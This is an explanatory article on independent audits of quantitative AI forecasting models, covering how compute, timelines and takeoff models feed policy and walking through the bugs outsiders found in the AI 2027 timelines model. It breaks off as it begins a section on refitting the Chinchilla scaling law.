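# Independent code audits of quantitative models that inform AI policy

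## The models, their routes into policy and the kinds of audit

Much of the public argument about how fast AI will advance, and what governments should do about it, relies on numbers from small quantitative models. A typical model is a spreadsheet or short program that a few people wrote and put online with an essay. It might estimate how much computing power was used to train an AI system, the year AI will write software without human help, or how fast AI will progress after that. In an independent code audit, someone who did not build the model checks it by running the code, fitting the data again, rebuilding the model from its description, or comparing its forecasts with what later happened.

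*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concluded that small teams build the influential forecasting models and that systematic outside review is missing. It called for independent replication, rival models with different structures, and "red teams" to find the conditions under which a forecast breaks down.

### Three families of model

A compute model estimates an amount of computation from facts about hardware and spending, such as how many chips a company ran and for how long. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a system's training compute is the total for its whole training run. The largest runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of the evidence for policymakers. Lawmakers who set legal thresholds in FLOP depend on compute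 models. Forecasters usually want the growth rate too. The same report estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year, and that better algorithms add a gain of two to six times a year. Multiplying the two gives growth in effective compute of 10 to 30 times a year, or 1,000 to 27,000 times over three years.

A timelines model uses a trend in measured AI ability and a definition of a target ability to estimate the date, or more often a spread of dates, when AI will reach that target. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors, from 2020, is an early example. Its estimate depends heavily on how much companies will spend, how much compute the task requires and how fast algorithms improve. Some newer models start instead from the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%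 or 80%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known time horizon measurements. AI 2027, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project released in April 2025, included a timelines model in its appendices, and outsiders later found bugs in that model's code.

A takeoff model estimates the time between one milestone and the next once AI does much of AI research, based on how much AI is estimated to speed up that research at each level of ability. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, described a feedback loop in which more capable systems do research faster, which makes the next systems more capable. The progress multiplier is the strength of this loop at a given moment. AI 2027 put it at 1.5 for early 2026, meaning that a year with AI help would bring as much progress in AI software as eighteen months without it. Later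 in the scenario, the loop carries AI from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. A takeoff model generally also needs a compute forecast and a starting date, so an error in either affects its result.

### Random draws, medians and intervals

METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at about 4 hours 49 minutes. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work. It has to double about 5.1 times, because log<sub>2</sub>(167 ÷ 4.82) ≈ 5.1. If each doubling takes six months, it will reach 167 hours in about 31 months.

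Nobody knows the doubling time that precisely, though, so the forecaster estimates that it lies between four and eight months. The forecaster then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from that range, calculates the wait, and repeats this ten thousand times. The median wait, the middle value when all ten thousand are sorted by length, is 31 months. Removing the shortest 5% and the longest 5% leaves a 90% interval, from about 21.5 to 40 months.

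The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for that one model runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates it by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the test tasks at random many times, refitting each time, and measuring how much the result varies. With six-month doublings, the wait is 39 months from the low end of the interval and 18 months from the high end. Uncertainty in the measurement alone shifts the date about as much as the whole range of doubling times did.

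An interval like this covers only what the forecaster allowed to vary. The example holds the doubling time constant within each run. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before (superexponential growth), the wait drops from 31 months to 25, and the horizon becomes infinite after 60 months, because the doubling times add up to 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60. The corresponding parameter in the AI Futures Project's newer timelines model also has a large effect. It can move the arrival of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, as one of the main contributors to METR's time-horizon paper has pointed out.

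The median in forecasts of this sort is also usually later than the most likely year, because the forecasts tend to have a long tail of late dates. The year 2027 in AI 2027, for example, was not the team's median. Lifland told AXRP that the team as a whole saw it as close to the single most likely year. He said the scenario's dates were close to the lead author's median when the team began writing, but that this median had moved later by the time they published.

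### How forecasts reached policymakers

The best-known case is US Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author. Vance told Douthat in a later interview that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", a remark quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong. News outlets differ on how certain it is that he meant AI 2027. Axios' *First look* (2026) says Vance read it, while the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* says only that he appeared to refer to it.

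None of these accounts describes Vance using a date or a probability from the timelines model, and none connects the model to a decision. The essay he read was mainly a story. Lifland told AXRP that the team did the timelines and takeoff forecasts fairly late, when moving the plot by a year would have required a lot of rewriting, and that the forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. The direction of the essay's influence is also disputed. Gyges argued that its plot about a race with China led people in government to take it as a case against regulation, roughly the opposite of what its authors wanted.

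METR's curve has a better-documented route into policy. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* explained the 50% time horizon. The full report of February 2026 charted the 80% horizon instead, which stood at tasks of about half an hour and was doubling roughly every seven months. If that continued, the report said, AI could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030. The report also warned that an 80% success rate is probably too low for unsupervised work in many professions, and that the test tasks lack the incomplete information and the coordination of real projects.

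Here the number was general evidence for policymakers, not tied to a particular decision. Australia's Department of Industry notes that the report aims to support informed policymaking and does not make specific recommendations. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* repeated the dates and added an implication, that this was the scenario in which AI becomes a real threat to jobs. The growth rate was also going out of date. A LessWrong post on METR's 2026 update, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, contrasted the old estimate of about 3.3-fold growth a year with roughly tenfold growth on the recent trend.

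The clearest application of a takeoff model to a live decision came in December 2026. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay on AI legislation, and announced steps the company had taken on its own. One was a delay of at least six weeks in its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. The next day, Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) reported that, according to the AI Futures Project's modelling, the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland added that the model was probably underestimating the effect slightly.

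In the model, the six-week hold causes a delay of only a few days, apparently in large part because Anthropic held back one training run while its research continued. A rule that affects the research itself has a larger effect in the same model. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimated that keeping this up throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, the estimated delays were about two months and 3.5 to five months, on the generous assumption that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. All of these estimates are medians of wide distributions.

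The two-to-three-day figure did not change Anthropic's decision, since it appeared afterwards, and there is no sign that any other forecasting model did. The paragraph on the delay, which StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gives two main reasons, the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Lotz (2026) reported the same reasons in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" compared with the gap between American AI companies, which is rarely more than a few months. Lifland was measuring the date at which dangerous capabilities arrive, so both can be right.

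The model could still affect the length of a legal waiting period, because Lifland cited its estimates when recommending a longer one. The modellers also have policy positions of their own. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had proposed US regulation in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), and the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence to 2040. These positions are a good reason for somebody else to run the model, though they are not evidence of a fault in it.

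Policymakers often hear predictions about AI that come with no model for an auditor to run. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript of a hearing on competition with China held by the House Select Committee on the CCP, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told members about a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced AI may come sooner than anyone is prepared for, but he named no forecast. CSET's *Testimony before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, a statement by another witness, quoted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on when they expect such systems. An auditor can test a consensus or a chief executive's hunch only by waiting to see whether it proves right.

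### Five questions for an auditor

Where there is a model, an audit can put five questions to it, and each misses things that another catches.

| Question | What the auditor does | What this can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code give the published numbers? | Runs the authors' code on their data (computational reproduction) | Missing files, a changed version of the code, results copied wrongly | A mistake inside the code, which comes out the same every time |
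| Does the code do what the write-up says? | Reads the code against the description, or writes the model again from the description (reimplementation) | Bugs and undocumented steps | Whether the described method makes sense |
| Does an independent fit agree? | Fits the model again with separate code (re-estimation) | Wrong estimates, intervals that are too narrow | Faults in data that both fits share |
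| Does the result survive reasonable changes? | Varies inputs and assumptions (sensitivity test) | Which assumptions carry the result | Which assumption is correct |
| Does it match events? | Runs the model backwards over the known past (backcast), or compares its forecasts with later events | That something is wrong, wherever it lies | What is wrong, or whether a hit was luck |

If the forecaster in the 31-month example typed a base-10 logarithm where the formula needs base 2, the program would calculate 1.5 doublings and a wait of nine months. This is a coding bug, because the code does something its author did not intend, and the author will normally fix it once somebody points it out. Rerunning the program will not expose the bug, because the answer will be nine months every time. Somebody has to read the line or rewrite the calculation from scratch. Reruns are still useful, and authors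 can make them easy. The package for *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence on AI progress, has a single entry point that rebuilds the paper's data, all six figures and the manuscript.

A fitting error is harder to spot, since every line of code may do what its author meant. The six-month doubling time presumably came from fitting a curve to measured data. If the fitting routine stopped before it reached the best curve, or the analyst accidentally dropped some points, the estimate is wrong for that data. A second fit with separate code will usually reveal such an error, but it won't reveal poor measurements, because two careful fits to the same bad data will agree.

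Critics who list disputed assumptions among a model's "errors" start an argument that reading the code cannot settle. In 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut one input, the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need, from three years to one after being impressed by the model Claude Opus 4.6. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or nine and a half months if each doubling takes six months. The cut reflected a change in Kokotajlo's judgement, not a bug fix or a new fit. An auditor can show how much a result depends on such a choice. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, does this with METR's data, using two trend lines, one of which puts the 80% horizon at a month of work in September 2028 and the other in August 2030. An auditor can also build a simpler model and check whether its answer differs much, as a METR researcher did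 with a cut-down version of the AI Futures Project's model, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*.

Charts and sentences can also mislead when the numbers behind them are sound. The METR author complains that people take a time horizon of four hours to mean that the AI can work alone for four hours. It means that the AI succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, and it usually finishes them much faster. An auditor can catch this kind of error without code by comparing the words with the quantity they describe. The same check applies to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which gives the growth in training compute by 2030 as 125-fold in one passage and roughly 3,000-fold in another. Both figures fit fivefold yearly growth, over three years (5³ = 125) and over five (5⁵ = 3,125), so perhaps they start from different dates. A policymaker who used only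 one of them would be off by a factor of about 25.

Comparing a model's results with events can reveal any of these mistakes, but only late and with little indication of the cause. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, fits a time-horizon curve for cyberattack tasks and warns that the curve is not a prediction. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded that trend too. The institute could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

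## Running the published code of the AI 2027 timelines model

Within three months of the AI 2027 timelines model's release in April 2025, two outsiders had examined it and found serious problems. They could do this because the code was public and only about 300 lines long. *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations* (Jurkovic and Lifland), the notes that come with the code, explains which script runs which forecast and invites people to try their own inputs.

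The program forecasts when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder for its internal use. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for every human engineer, using 5% of its computing budget.

The model has two versions. "Time horizon extension" projects METR's trend forward until it reaches the level the forecasters think a superhuman coder needs. "Benchmarks and gaps" starts from a test of AI research skill and adds estimates for what the test leaves out. Lifland gave more weight to "benchmarks and gaps", but the auditors concentrated on "time horizon extension". "Benchmarks and gaps" reuses much of the method from "time horizon extension".

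### From a 15-minute task to a date

Each run of the time horizon version draws random values for the inputs below, except the starting horizon, which is fixed. The brackets give 80% ranges.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting 80% time horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Current doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance of exponential, superexponential or subexponential growth | 45%, 45%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
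| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Extra time to make it fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Progress multiplier once it exists | 8.5 (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 (2 to 20) |
| Companies' lead over public releases | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

Lifland's central values are enough to follow the calculation. The starting horizon of 15 minutes is METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025. The timelines model counts a year as 2,000 working hours, so a ten-year horizon is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the starting horizon. Reaching it takes log<sub>2</sub>(80,000) ≈ 16.3 doublings.

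In an exponential run, every doubling takes 4.5 months, and all the doublings together take 73 months. In a superexponential run, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which reduces the total to 37 months. (In the rarer subexponential runs, each doubling takes 10% longer.) The program then adds the four months for speed and cost, which brings the totals to 77 and 41 months.

Those are months at the 2024 pace of progress, and the model assumes that the pace will rise as AI helps with research. The program simulates one day at a time and counts each day as slightly more progress than the last. It attributes half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and AI help speeds up only the algorithmic half. In the published code, this shortens 77 months to about 40, and 41 months to about 21.

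Finally, the program subtracts 1.2 months, because companies have their best systems before the public does. Counting from April 2025, the result is July 2028 with exponential growth and December 2026 with superexponential growth. Lifland's published median, August 2027, falls between the two, as expected from a mixture of both kinds of run.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Lifland and Jurkovic described the superexponential curve in a sentence and gave no formula for it. The formula comes from *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the longer of the two audits, which titotal published in June 2025. The author, a computational physicist who claims no special expertise in AI, had Lifland check the article for factual errors.

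Write T<sub>0</sub> for the current doubling time and a for the fraction by which each doubling shortens, here 0.1. The second doubling takes (1 − a)T<sub>0</sub>, the third takes (1 − a)<sup>2</sup>T<sub>0</sub>, and so on. Adding up the first n of them gives

t = T<sub>0</sub> × (1 − (1 − a)<sup>n</sup>) / a

Rearranged, this is (1 − a)<sup>n</sup> = 1 − at/T<sub>0</sub>, so n = ln(1 − at/T<sub>0</sub>) / ln(1 − a). A horizon that starts at H<sub>0</sub> and doubles n times reaches H<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>n</sup>, which works out as

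H(t) = H<sub>0</sub>(1 − at/T<sub>0</sub>)<sup>ln 2 / ln(1 − a)</sup>

The exponent is negative, about −6.6 when a is 0.1. As t approaches T<sub>0</sub>/a, the bracket shrinks to zero and the horizon becomes infinite. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, that happens after 45 months, not counting any speedup from AI research. Starting from 15 minutes, the horizon is about 38 hours after two years, five working years after three, and more than nine million working years after 44 months. Past 45 months the bracket is negative and the formula gives complex numbers, as titotal found when entering a date in 2030.

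A curve that becomes infinite can still be a decent approximation over a short stretch, as titotal concedes, and the simulation stops using this one at the superhuman coder threshold. It is more troubling that H<sub>0</sub> appears in the formula only as a multiplier, so it has no effect on when the curve becomes infinite.

Peter Johnson, the other auditor, had reported in online comments in April 2025 that, as a result, the forecast hardly responds to how capable AI is now. The superexponential runs, which had 40% to 45% of the weight, determined the early half of the distribution almost regardless of the other inputs. When Johnson varied the starting horizon in those runs from 15 milliseconds to four hours, the arrival dates barely changed.

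titotal credits a Reddit user called mambo-12345 with an even more extreme test. This user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which makes the AI 60 billion times worse. The peak of the forecast stayed in mid-2026, and the median moved to 2035.

The formula explains both results. A start at 15 nanoseconds requires about 36 extra doublings. In an exponential run with central values, these doublings add 161 months, or more than 13 years. In a superexponential run, they come at the end of the curve, where they take almost no time, so the wait grows from 37 months to just under 45. The superexponential runs therefore keep the peak where it was, but the median moves because it falls among the quicker of the remaining runs.

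Lifland first replied that medians of 2027 and 2035 were very different results. The medians did differ greatly, but the runs Johnson had complained about did not, and Lifland soon agreed that the model's behaviour at very low starting horizons was unreasonable.

The superexponential curve also makes the two forecasters look more in agreement than they were. Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but on this curve the difference moves the forecast date by less than eight months. Both forecasters' medians from this version fell in 2027, so a reader could easily think they had reached the same answer independently.

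### Running the model backwards

Neither forecaster had checked what the model implied about the past. titotal ran the program's daily steps backwards from 2025 and got a progress multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022. Taken literally, that would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down substantially in 2022. Jurkovic, however, estimated that chatbots and coding assistants from 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

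In titotal's view the authors had picked an unjustified equation. The authors looked again and found that the code did not do what Lifland had meant it to do. Their full reply late in 2025, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, sets out the error. The program has to fill in the multiplier between its starting value, about 1.1, and its value at the superhuman coder stage, 8.5 in Lifland's central estimate. If x is the share of the journey completed, the two formulas are:

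- published code: 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)<sup>x</sup>
- intended: 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)<sup>x</sup>

Lifland meant to interpolate only the speedup, the part of the multiplier above 1, because his intuition was that going from a 10% speedup to 20% is about as hard as going from 20% to 40%. The code instead interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway to a superhuman coder, it therefore used 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, instead of the intended 1.87, which is 1 plus the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5. Both formulas give the same values at the start and end, so checking only those would not have exposed the mistake. Before the starting point, the published formula falls towards zero, while the intended one levels off at 1.

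Half of progress comes from computing power. With that averaged in, the pace at the halfway point is about 2.03 times the 2024 rate in the published code and 1.43 times in the intended version. With Lifland's central values, the fix increases the time needed for 77 months of progress from about 40 months to about 50, and for 41 months of progress from about 21 months to about 27. In the full simulation, the fix moves the median nine months later.

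Whether this was a bug depends on what Lifland intended, and the write-up was too vague to show that. The best evidence is in the code, which stored the multipliers with 1 already subtracted. AI Futures Project points out that this would be odd if the plan was to interpolate the full multiplier. This argument is fairly convincing, but a precise formula in the write-up would have let anyone find the mismatch in minutes.

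The authors also repeated titotal's comparison with METR's past measurements. In the published version, the superexponential curve matched the measurements poorly and the exponential curve did somewhat better. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fits well and the exponential one fits the earliest points worse. The authors admit that the good fit is largely luck, since they hadn't tried this comparison before publishing, and say they would have found the bug if they had.

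The forecasters had expected the exponential curve to fit older data poorly, because they based it on the recent, faster pace. METR's figures gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, and the forecasters settled on 4.5. titotal saw the poor fit as a reason to estimate the long-run trend instead, because the faster pace might be temporary. The forecasters added a note to the write-up that the 4.5 months extends the current pace into the future. By early December 2025 they had lengthened their estimate to between 5.5 and 6 months.

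### The benchmark fit that never reached the simulation

The benchmarks-and-gaps version begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the best AI scores over time to estimate when AI would reach a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. Their estimate was 2026. An ordinary reader would assume that the simulation started from this result.

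The code contains no function that uses the RE-Bench data, as titotal found by reading it. The program takes the date from a range that each forecaster typed in. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026.

The write-up did include the ranges for this input, in a table in the RE-Bench section. titotal at first accused it of leaving the input out and called that a falsehood, but later corrected the article and apologised. The article still maintains that the write-up gave the impression that the simulation used the fitted curve.

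AI Futures Project replied that the two forecasters gave different ranges, which they could not have done if both had used the output of one curve, and that the reason for adjusting the curve appeared right below the ranges. A careful reader could have worked out that the ranges were not simply the curve's output. But the reason given was that the curve was probably a little too fast, which supports later dates, and Jurkovic's range was earlier than the curve's range of early 2026 to early 2027. The write-up now describes the forecasts as "informed by but not only derived from" the fit.

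The fit was also a problem because a logistic curve levels off at a ceiling that is very hard to estimate from early data. When titotal let the fitting routine choose the ceiling, it came out barely above the scores AI had already reached, which nobody believed. Lifland and Jurkovic instead set it at about 2.0 by judgement. They reported that moving it by 0.25 changed the date by only about half a year, but they tested only ceilings above the target of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach the target. Lifland and Jurkovic defend setting a ceiling by judgement, but they basically agree that the RE-Bench step had no point, which they blame on a lack of time, and they have since dropped it.

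### The chart

Far fewer people ran the code than saw a chart of METR's measurements with a curve rising steeply to a superhuman coder in early 2027. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the AI 2027 scenario to make it more engaging, described a version of the chart as showing AI 2027's prediction. Kokotajlo posted that a new data point seemed consistent with it.

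The curve did not come from the timelines model. The model makes each doubling 10% shorter than the last, while the curve uses 15%, and titotal could not find the chart in the code. The chart's original version also left out METR's two earliest models and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland confirmed that the curve was only a rough illustration. After comparing it with simulated runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that it did not represent them.

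The authors themselves found another bug in the chart well after that exchange. It is unrelated to the interpolation error and does not affect the forecast. The plotting code made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, when it should have made each doubling of the horizon 15% easier. If the horizon grows from 16 seconds to 256, it doubles four times, so the gain should apply four times. But its base-2 logarithm grows from 4 to 8, which is only one doubling, so the faulty code would apply the gain once.

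The resulting curve rose faster in 2025 than almost all of the timelines model's runs, then reached a similar level at the start of 2027. AI Futures Project apologised for the bug but argued that the chart had, if anything, understated its case. New AI models that matched the steep curve were ahead of the timelines model's central run, so a correct chart would have made them look like stronger evidence for short timelines.

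The direction of that argument is right, but it concerns how fast the horizon was doubling in 2025 and, as the authors acknowledge, is mostly not evidence that growth is superexponential. Even the doubling time was hard to estimate from a single new point. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. That implies a doubling time of about seven months counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, or a little over five counting from the forecast's publication, when the simulation starts with a horizon of 15 minutes.

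### What the corrections added up to

Johnson's criticisms led to changes before titotal's article appeared. In an update dated May 2025, Lifland revised the time horizon version, and the median moved from August 2027 to February 2029. Lifland and Jurkovic report that the largest effect, 13 months, came from a better treatment of diminishing returns, the tendency of each software advance to take more research than the last. Another five months came from making superexponential growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones. These changes improved the method rather than fixing coding errors.

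The interpolation bug was still there after that update. Fixing it accounts for the remaining nine months, from February to November 2029. According to the AI Futures Project, all the fixes and improvements together cut the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

The authors call this a substantial change, but one that is normal in a young field. They cite an earlier takeoff model by Tom Davidson, where correcting some key inputs moved the median from around 2040 to around 2030. The new median of November 2029 is well inside Lifland's original 80% range of October 2025 to 2039, but the median wait measured from April 2025 almost doubled, from 28 months to 55. Corrections that can move a forecast a decade earlier or two years later are a good argument for checking models before publication.

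Lifland's breakdown used 5,000 simulations for each change, and he warns that the effects are not precise to within a month or two, so small differences between runs mean little. titotal noticed that the code seems to take its starting date from the computer's clock. If so, someone who runs it a year later with the same inputs will get a later forecast.

### Superexponential growth

The authors accept that they explained superexponential growth poorly in April 2025, but they disagree that they gave it too much weight. They now think they should have given it a probability above 45%.

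Their main argument relies on the definition of a time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people. By that definition, an AI that beats the best humans at coding tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. An exponential curve never becomes infinite, so if a finite amount of training and research can produce such an AI, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. METR's researchers made the same argument in their time horizon paper.

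The authors also argue that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, splitting up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that improves at these skills for one long task, they say, improves at them for most others.

If its premises are true, the argument from infinity shows that the curve must eventually bend upwards, but not that the bend begins at 15 minutes or that each doubling should take 10% less time. AI Futures Project concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until near the end, though Lifland thinks this less likely. The April 2025 write-up expressed uncertainty about whether infinite horizons would ever be reached.

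Lifland, the lead modeller, later tested the shape of the curve against his own experience of coding projects. He estimated how much harder it is to extend the length of tasks an AI can do at different task lengths, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling of task length takes about 7% less effort than the last, while his comparison of weeks with years implied 30% less. By these estimates, a constant 10% is too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. The team tried other formulas, found none that was as simple and fitted better, and kept the same shape with a median of 8%.

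The past data can't be used to determine which growth curve is right. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 points, and they fit almost equally well. One had the superexponential shape from AI 2027 and became infinite by 2030. The other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. In the same article, titotal also drew six curves through the data, with arguments for ignoring some of the points, and got dates for a superhuman coder ranging from 2026 to never. The AI 2027 authors liked this part and said it would have suited their own blog. They agree that the measurements are weak evidence for superexponential growth, and add that the measurements are also weak evidence against it.

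Two of the original supporting arguments also had problems. One was that the underlying trend was steeper because companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. But if companies took longer to release older models, those models reached their abilities earlier than the chart shows, and correcting for this spreads the points further apart in time and makes the recent trend shallower. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

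The other was METR's finding that doublings had sped up since 2024. Johnson objected that this counted the evidence twice, since the model separately assumes that AI is already speeding up research, which would produce the same pattern. Lifland answered that these are different mechanisms, which is true, but a single speedup in the data can't count in full as evidence for both.

The curve is hardest to believe at very long horizons. With central values, the horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. Critics asked what could cause this, because a company can't add much computing power, data or staff in five weeks, and the model counts AI's help with research separately. The authors would have to answer that general skills carry over from one horizon length to the next. Few simulated runs depend on horizons that long, so the objection applies more to the curve's shape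 than to the forecast dates.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers some newer support for the skills argument. It argues that growth is already superexponential for software tasks whose results an AI can easily check. An AI that can notice and undo its own mistakes can keep working, however long the task is. But the article also describes AIs making poor judgements and failing to recognise their mistakes on many other kinds of work, and a superhuman coder would have to do plenty of that work too.

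The authors have a reasonable case that growth will become superexponential at some stage, but a much weaker case that it will follow this particular curve from the start. The early dates in the original forecast depended on that second assumption.

### Shifting the curve

The authors respond that the user in the 15-nanosecond test changed one input but should have changed two. If doublings get easier as AI improves, an AI with a far shorter horizon must be at an earlier, slower part of the curve. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore lengthen the current doubling time to match, which shifts the whole curve to the right.

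Done this way, the test gives a sensible result. An AI that starts 36 doublings lower on the same curve would have an initial doubling time of about 16 years and would need roughly 160 years to reach a time horizon of 15 minutes, far too slow a pace to produce a superhuman coder in 2026.

The published program doesn't make this adjustment. The starting horizon is a separate setting, and users get no warning when they change it alone. As another remedy, Lifland and Jurkovic had suggested in the May 2025 update that users who greatly lower the starting horizon also lower the probability of superexponential growth. Either remedy would help, but users have to know about it.

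The fix also matters for realistic errors in the starting horizon. Suppose the true starting horizon was 7.5 minutes instead of 15. With Lifland's central values, a superexponential run then takes less than one month longer before speedups in the published code, but five months longer if the curve is shifted as the authors recommend. The authors dismissed titotal's request for a range around the 15 minutes partly because it would not change the result much. The effect would still be modest with a shifted curve, but in the published code it is several times too small.

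Shifting the curve does not resolve another of Johnson's complaints. In the superexponential runs, the time to infinity is the current doubling time divided by a, and both numbers are judgements. Varying the doubling time alone over its 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months moves the time to infinity from 25 months to 90. The original model allowed no uncertainty about a. When Lifland added some in May 2025, the median moved by only a month, but that is little evidence of how much a matters, because spreading draws around the same central value tends to leave the median about where it was. Halving a to 0.05 would double the time to infinity.

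### A flawed model or none

The deepest disagreement is about whether anyone should use such a model to make decisions. titotal accepts rough models as an intellectual exercise but objects to people making life decisions because of this one. titotal argues that a model in physics needs a strong theoretical basis or a good match with existing data before anyone acts on it, and that the AI 2027 model has neither. titotal instead recommends looking for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI.

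AI Futures Project answers that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes plus modelling is better than vibes alone. People can't avoid assuming something about timing. Law school has a high upfront cost and benefits spread over decades, so deciding whether to go without considering AI amounts to assuming that it will arrive late. The project also favours plans that hold up under uncertainty, which it says have to work if advanced AI comes soon.

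This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ignore the question, but titotal doesn't want to. Both sides want robust plans and think the uncertainty is very large. They disagree about whether the simulation adds anything to its developers' judgement.

In April 2025, Lifland's two models had medians of August 2027 and December 2028, while his overall forecast, which allowed for things the models left out, had a median of 2030. The corrected time horizon model gave November 2029, close to his overall forecast. This supports combining models with judgement, since his judgement made up for errors that nobody had found yet. It also suggests that the simulation's 2027 figure was less reliable than his judgement.

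The best argument for publishing is that other people can find the mistakes. When an expert only announces a date of 2027, others have no formula to run backwards as a check. Here two outsiders found faults that changed the median by more than two years, the authors paid each of them a $500 bounty, and the next model improved as a result. This benefit depends on readers treating the first version as a draft, but many people encountered it as part of a gripping story. Lifland told AXRP that the team chose to write a scenario partly because it makes the subject feel more real than an abstract argument does.

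The authors have partly conceded that point. They note that the home page called the scenario a best guess and compared the exercise to wargaming, and that the scenario spread widely while the timelines model did not. But the forecast's own page had no clear warning until December 2025, when they added that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

For policymakers, the useful comparison is between the model's probabilities of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, which were 55% in April 2025 and 30% after the corrections. The bugs make no difference to preparations that are worth making even at 30%. A measure justified only if the probability is above half would have met that threshold in April 2025 but not after the corrections. Such a measure would have needed a much firmer basis than this model could provide.

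The team had replaced the model by the end of 2025. The new simulation starts in 2012 so that users can compare each run with what actually happened. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the new model puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it assumes smaller research speedups before that point. The interpolation bug had exaggerated these speedups in the old model.

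## Refitting the Chinchilla scaling law from a published figure

In 2022, researchers at the AI company DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling law, the best-known formula about training language models. It predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it was trained on. The auditors of AI 2027 could download the code they were checking, but outsiders checking this formula had to work from a PDF of the paper. In 2024, four researchers at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, recovered 245 data points from a chart in the paper, fitted the formula again and got different coefficients.

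### The formula

The Chinchilla formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

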